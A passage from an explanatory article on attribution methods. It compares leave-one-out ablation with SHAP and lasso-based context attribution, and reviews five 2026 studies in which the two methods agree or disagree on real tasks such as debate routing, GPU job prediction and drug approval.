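3. Use lasso regression to predict the log-odds from which sources are present. The coefficients are the scores.

Lasso regression suits this task because a response usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 shortened prompts for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would take 99 runs. They tested their method, ContextCite, with two language models on question answering and news summaries. With 32 prompts, it did at least as well as leave-one-out and the other methods at finding the sources whose removal made the response less probable. When attackers had planted instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked the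 planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

The two methods treat overlap differently. Suppose a response depends on two letters, and its log-odds rise by 4 when the model has the information it needs. Either each letter contains all of the information, or each contains half and the model needs both. With many random prompts and no lasso penalty, the scores on the log-odds scale are:

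| Method | Either letter is enough | Both letters are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Linear fit to random ablations | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Unlike leave-one-out, the linear fit detects the letters in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish the cases because it has no term for the combination.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither is positive without the other. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms for different sets of inputs and assumes that only a few terms are large. It chooses which inputs to remove with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so it can find the large terms without testing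 every combination.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20. For long inputs, it predicted the model's output after random removals up to 20 per cent better than methods without interactions. But with the paper's settings, explaining one response with 1,000 inputs takes about 38,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when a large combination of inputs matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees.

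With only a few sources, the analyst doesn't need these approximations and can run the model on every subset.

### Removing a whole modality

A *multimodal* model combines several kinds of input, called modalities, such as images and text. The hospital could treat its X-rays as one group and its notes as another. To remove the X-rays, it can train a new model without them, or keep the existing model and replace them with blank images or other patients' X-rays. If the existing model was trained with masks, the hospital can also mask the X-rays.

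*MM-SHAP* (2022) instead measures each modality's share of the SHAP values. For a model with text and images, the text share is

T-SHAP = (sum of |φ| over the text) / (sum of |φ| over the text and the image)

where φ is the SHAP value of one piece of text or one image region. The image share, V-SHAP, is 100 per cent minus T-SHAP. Because the formula takes absolute values before adding, effects that cancel within a modality still increase its share.

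MM-SHAP doesn't use the correct answers, so it can be used on a model that fails at its task. One version of the image-and-text model ALBEF classified correct captions as false every time. Removing the images could not have lowered its accuracy on those captions, but its average T-SHAP was 62.4 per cent. Another version, trained to find the object a phrase describes, had a T-SHAP of 56.0 per cent.

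The shares also can't show whether a model needs both modalities. T-SHAP could be 50 per cent both for a model that has to compare a caption with an image and for one that could get the full answer from either. Retraining without the images would greatly reduce accuracy in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

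## What have side-by-side comparisons on real tasks found?

With real data, analysts don't know the formula behind the outcome, so they can't check each score against the correct value as they could in a simulation. But when a study uses both ablation and SHAP on the same task, its other results can help test explanations for why the two methods agree or disagree. The five 2026 studies described here were selected to illustrate different patterns, so they can't show how often the methods agree.

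### The same two leading groups in a debate router

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer. *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) introduces a router that chooses how the copies exchange evidence about an image, a recording or a video. The copies can use text, a graph of objects and events, pieces of the original input, or any combination of these, for a total of seven options. One boosted tree model predicts whether each option would lead to a correct answer, and another predicts how many tokens it would use.

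The router has about 100 features in four groups:

- **Evidence needed:** what kind of evidence the question requires.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the language model is of its first answer.
- **Evidence available:** whether the input seems to contain the missing evidence.
- **Expected gain:** how much new evidence each option would add.

Fan and colleagues trained a separate router for each kind of input, using 500 questions about images and 250 each about audio and video. They removed each feature group in turn, retrained both tree models, and measured the accuracy of the final answers on eight benchmarks. The table compares the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with each group's share of the absolute SHAP values in the model that predicts correctness.

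| Group | Images: loss | Images: SHAP | Audio: loss | Audio: SHAP | Video: loss | Video: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | 0.5 | 14.8% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.4 | 10.0% |
| Uncertainty | 0.9 | 38.1% | 0.4 | 9.8% | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| Evidence available | 0.7 | 25.3% | 0.7 | 31.8% | 1.5 | 39.8% |
| Expected gain | 0.4 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 48.3% | 1.3 | 48.9% |

For each kind of input, both methods rank the same two groups highest. Group size doesn't explain the result for images, where uncertainty ranks first with only 16 of the 109 features. For audio and video, the two methods put the leading groups in opposite order. The cost model may be the reason, because ablation retrains it too, and available evidence ranks first in its own SHAP values for every kind of input.

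The methods also cover slightly different features. The SHAP shares include only numeric features (71 of the 109 for images), while ablation also removed the features derived from text.

The agreement is most convincing for video. When Fan and colleagues retrained the full router with five seeds, accuracy on the two video benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.11 points, far less than the 0.9-point gap between the second and third groups. For images and audio, this gap is 0.2 points and the standard deviations on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so other seeds could have produced a different leading pair. Fan and colleagues report no seed variation or intervals for the routers with a group removed.

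Fan and colleagues conclude that the groups are complementary and that the router doesn't depend on any one of them. The numbers support the first conclusion fairly well. On images, the router is 2.8 points more accurate than a fixed rule of always sharing text and pieces of the input, and the four losses add up to 2.5. On video, its advantage is 3.3 points and the losses add up to 3.5. If the groups mostly repeated one another, the losses would add up to much less than the advantage. The second conclusion is weaker, because a loss of 1.5 points is almost half of the router's advantage on video, even though it is small relative to an accuracy of 77.1 per cent.

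Routers trained on only one kind of feature give a different ranking. On video, the router with only expected-gain features was the least accurate of the four, at about 72.6 per cent, although it used the fewest tokens. The router with only question features was the most accurate, at about 75.5 per cent. Yet SHAP ranks the expected-gain group first, and removing it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, so expected gain seems to be useful mainly in combination with other groups.

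Some of the ablation losses may come from the retraining itself. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues masked the trained router's features about missing and available evidence without retraining it. Average accuracy over the eight benchmarks fell by 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 when they removed the available-evidence group and retrained. If the masking hid all the information in those features, a well-trained new router should have done at least as well as the masked one. The new routers had so few training questions that they probably had some avoidable error, which would make the group's LOGO score too high.

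### A disagreement about the largest group

In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) predicted whether a computing job would ever become ready to run after being assigned to a machine with graphics processors (GPUs). In about 40 million job records from the Chinese company Alibaba, 52.7 per cent never became ready.

They fitted boosted trees to a sample of 2,006,496 records, using nine features in five groups, and kept each machine's records in a single fold. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's absolute SHAP value over 20,000 held-out records and added up the averages in each group. For ablation, they fitted separate models and measured how far AUC fell from 0.817. The table also includes each group's SHAP score divided by its number of features.

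| Group | Features | SHAP score | SHAP per feature | AUC loss when removed | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 4 | 0.987 | 0.247 | 0.033 | 0.615 |
| Duration | 1 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.067 | 0.657 |
| GPU model | 1 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Scheduling | 2 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.013 | – |
| Request size | 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.010 | – |

SHAP and ablation put the same three groups at the top and request size last, but SHAP ranks job profile first and ablation ranks it third. Job profile covers the type of job, the type of AI model, the priority, and whether the job uses generative AI.

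Zhang and Liao give two reasons. Adding absolute values favours a group with four features, and ablation gives little credit for information that other groups can replace.

The numbers support the first reason better. Dividing by the number of features is only a rough correction. It ranks the top three groups in the same order as ablation does but reverses the last two. If replaceable information were the main reason, job profile should rank higher when used alone than when the other groups are present, but its AUC alone is the lowest of the three.

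Overlap between groups plays some part. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Job profile alone raises this by 0.115, but adding it to the other groups raises AUC by only 0.033, or 28 per cent as much. For duration, the figure is 43 per cent. The five losses add up to 0.164, about half of the full model's advantage of 0.317 over guessing. These sums are only a rough guide, because gains in AUC don't add up exactly even when groups are independent.

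A better test of the first reason would be to add the signed SHAP values within each record before taking absolute values. This requires no new training, but Zhang and Liao don't report it. They also report no results for removing groups together and no intervals for the losses. In their main results, the 95 per cent interval for the full model's AUC extended about 0.006 either side. If the losses were measured with similar precision, the gap of 0.026 between duration and GPU model would be clear, but the gap of 0.008 between GPU model and job profile might not be.

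### Two descriptions of the same model

In *MODELLENS*, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recommend AI models for a dataset without running them on it. The network learned from 1.62 million published evaluation results covering 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets.

Cai and colleagues scored five inputs: the ID, name and description of the AI model, and the ID and description of the dataset. Each input is a feature group, since a description, for example, enters the network as 1,536 numbers. For each input, they compared two scores, the drop in performance when they removed it and a Shapley-style average of its contribution to different subsets of the inputs.

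The two methods disagreed about the model's name and description. Each of these inputs was useful on its own but added much less when the other was present, so both received more credit from the Shapley-style scores than from ablation. Cai and colleagues attribute this to overlapping information. That fits the two-group identity, in which redundancy makes a group's score on its own higher than its leave-out score. The overlap is plausible because a model's name often includes its family and size, which its description is likely to repeat.

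The size of the overlap is unclear. Cai and colleagues show the scores in a chart without giving the numbers, and they don't say whether they retrained the network for each subset. They ran every experiment with three seeds but report only one run, because the seeds made little difference compared with the gaps between methods. Those gaps were large, and on new datasets their network had a rank correlation of 0.745 with the true order of the models, while the next best method had 0.253. Differences between seeds could be small compared with that gap and still change the order of two inputs.

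They also don't report removing the name and description together, which would have taken little extra time, since a full training run took six to eight hours. Removing both might still lower performance only slightly, because the network receives each model's family and size as separate inputs and could use those instead.

### A joint loss that points to redundancy

*Self-consistency* is a way to improve a language model's answers by having it answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) replaced this vote with boosted trees that rank the candidate answers using five features. They tested the method on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and HotpotQA, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with up to 99 answers per question.

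They measured accuracy without each feature and without each pair of features. On MATH500, two features made almost no difference when removed separately, but removing both lowered accuracy by 5.7 per cent relative to the full ranker:

- *Ratio to best* is the number of times an answer occurs, divided by the number for the most common answer.
- *Shared checkpoints* counts the points at which different solutions with the same answer follow similar reasoning.

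The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, which points to redundancy. On balance, each feature can substitute for the other. If each separate loss on MATH500 was at most 1 per cent, the overlap is at least 5.7 − 1 − 1 = 3.7 per cent. For features that are useful only together, like Z and W in the earlier product example, the joint loss is smaller than the sum. Marina and colleagues instead call features like those tested here complementary and see the result as a strong sign that the ranker relies on their combination.

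The definitions suggest that either feature alone lets the ranker identify the common answers, which is the information that an ordinary vote uses. The number of shared checkpoints is a total over all solutions with the same answer, so it tends to be higher for common answers. Without either feature, the ranker loses much of that information.

The same explanation fits the factual questions, where the joint loss exceeded the separate losses most clearly for ratio to best and the distance of an answer's meaning from the average of all the answers. This average counts each answer as many times as it occurs, so common answers tend to be close to it.

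The SHAP analysis does provide evidence of interaction. Marina and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of one feature against its values and coloured the points by a second feature. On PopQA, for example, being close to the average helped an answer more when it was not the most common one. If the SHAP values account for dependence between features, correlation could also produce some of this pattern.

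Two features can interact in the ranker's scores and still be redundant for its accuracy, because trees that combine both in a complicated way can perform almost as well with only one.

The size of the joint loss is uncertain. The published settings fix one random seed, the ablation results have no uncertainty intervals, and each of the 500 problems in MATH500 accounts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The paper shows the features' overall SHAP importance only in charts, so there is no numerical ranking to compare with the ablation.

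### Predicting drug approvals before and after 2015

Splitting data by time can test whether an ablation result holds for later cases. Paterson (2026), in *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas*, studied 26,278 pairs of a disease and a gene that drugs target to treat it. In 1,364 pairs (5.2 per cent), a drug had been approved. In the rest, no drug had gone beyond the first two phases of clinical trials.

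The features were scores for six types of evidence from the Open Targets database: genetic association, somatic mutation (changes in DNA that arise during life, as in tumours), mentions in the scientific literature, gene activity, animal models and affected biological pathways. Paterson trained boosted trees with seven combinations of these features and tested them with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all pairs with the same gene in one fold. Paterson also trained them on approvals up to 2015 and tested them on later ones.

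The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Random guessing would score about 0.05 in both tests.

| Features | Cross-validation (± standard deviation across folds) | Later approvals |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.109 ± 0.017 | 0.099 |
| Without literature | 0.084 ± 0.008 | 0.072 |
| Without genetic association | 0.106 ± 0.017 | 0.104 |
| Without somatic mutation | 0.107 ± 0.018 | 0.147 |
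| Literature only | 0.099 ± 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Genetic association only | 0.062 ± 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Genetic association and literature | 0.092 ± 0.014 | 0.128 |

Removing literature lowers the score by a similar amount in cross-validation (0.025) and on later approvals (0.027). SHAP also ranks literature first, with a mean absolute value of 0.44, compared with 0.11 for somatic mutation and 0.08 for genetic association.

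Removing somatic mutation made almost no difference in cross-validation but raised the score on later approvals by nearly half, from 0.099 to 0.147. The feature made predictions worse in this test, even though it had the second-highest SHAP value of the three. These findings are compatible because SHAP doesn't measure accuracy. In the SHAP analysis, high somatic mutation scores lowered the predicted chance of approval, and that relation may not have held after 2015.

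The size of the improvement is uncertain because the later test set contained only 150 approved pairs, and Paterson gives no interval or repeated seeds for it. The boosted trees may also have been a poor choice of model, since logistic regression scored 0.121 with all six features in cross-validation. On later approvals, the trees did better with literature alone than with all six features, another sign that they used some features badly.

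Genetic association has a small leave-out score even though it is strongly related to approval. Of the pairs with genetic evidence, 13.6 per cent were approved, compared with 4.6 per cent of the others. A simple reason for the small score is that only 6.3 per cent of pairs have any genetic evidence, and the feature can't help distinguish among the rest. Paterson suggests instead that other features partly duplicate the genetic evidence, but genetic association raises the score by only 0.010 on its own, so there is little to duplicate.

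Literature overlaps more with the other evidence. Compared with guessing, literature alone adds 0.047, the other five features together add 0.033, and all six add 0.057. About 0.023 of the improvement is therefore available from either source.

Paterson doubts that the literature score reflects information available before approval. Researchers publish more about a gene after a drug that targets it is approved, so the score may partly record the outcome. The split by time can't show whether this happened, because the scores for all pairs include publications up to 2024. The score for a drug approved in 2016 could include eight years of later papers. SHAP can't show it either, since a model will rely heavily on a leaked feature that predicts well. To measure the leak, Paterson would need the literature scores from before each approval, which Open Targets doesn't provide.
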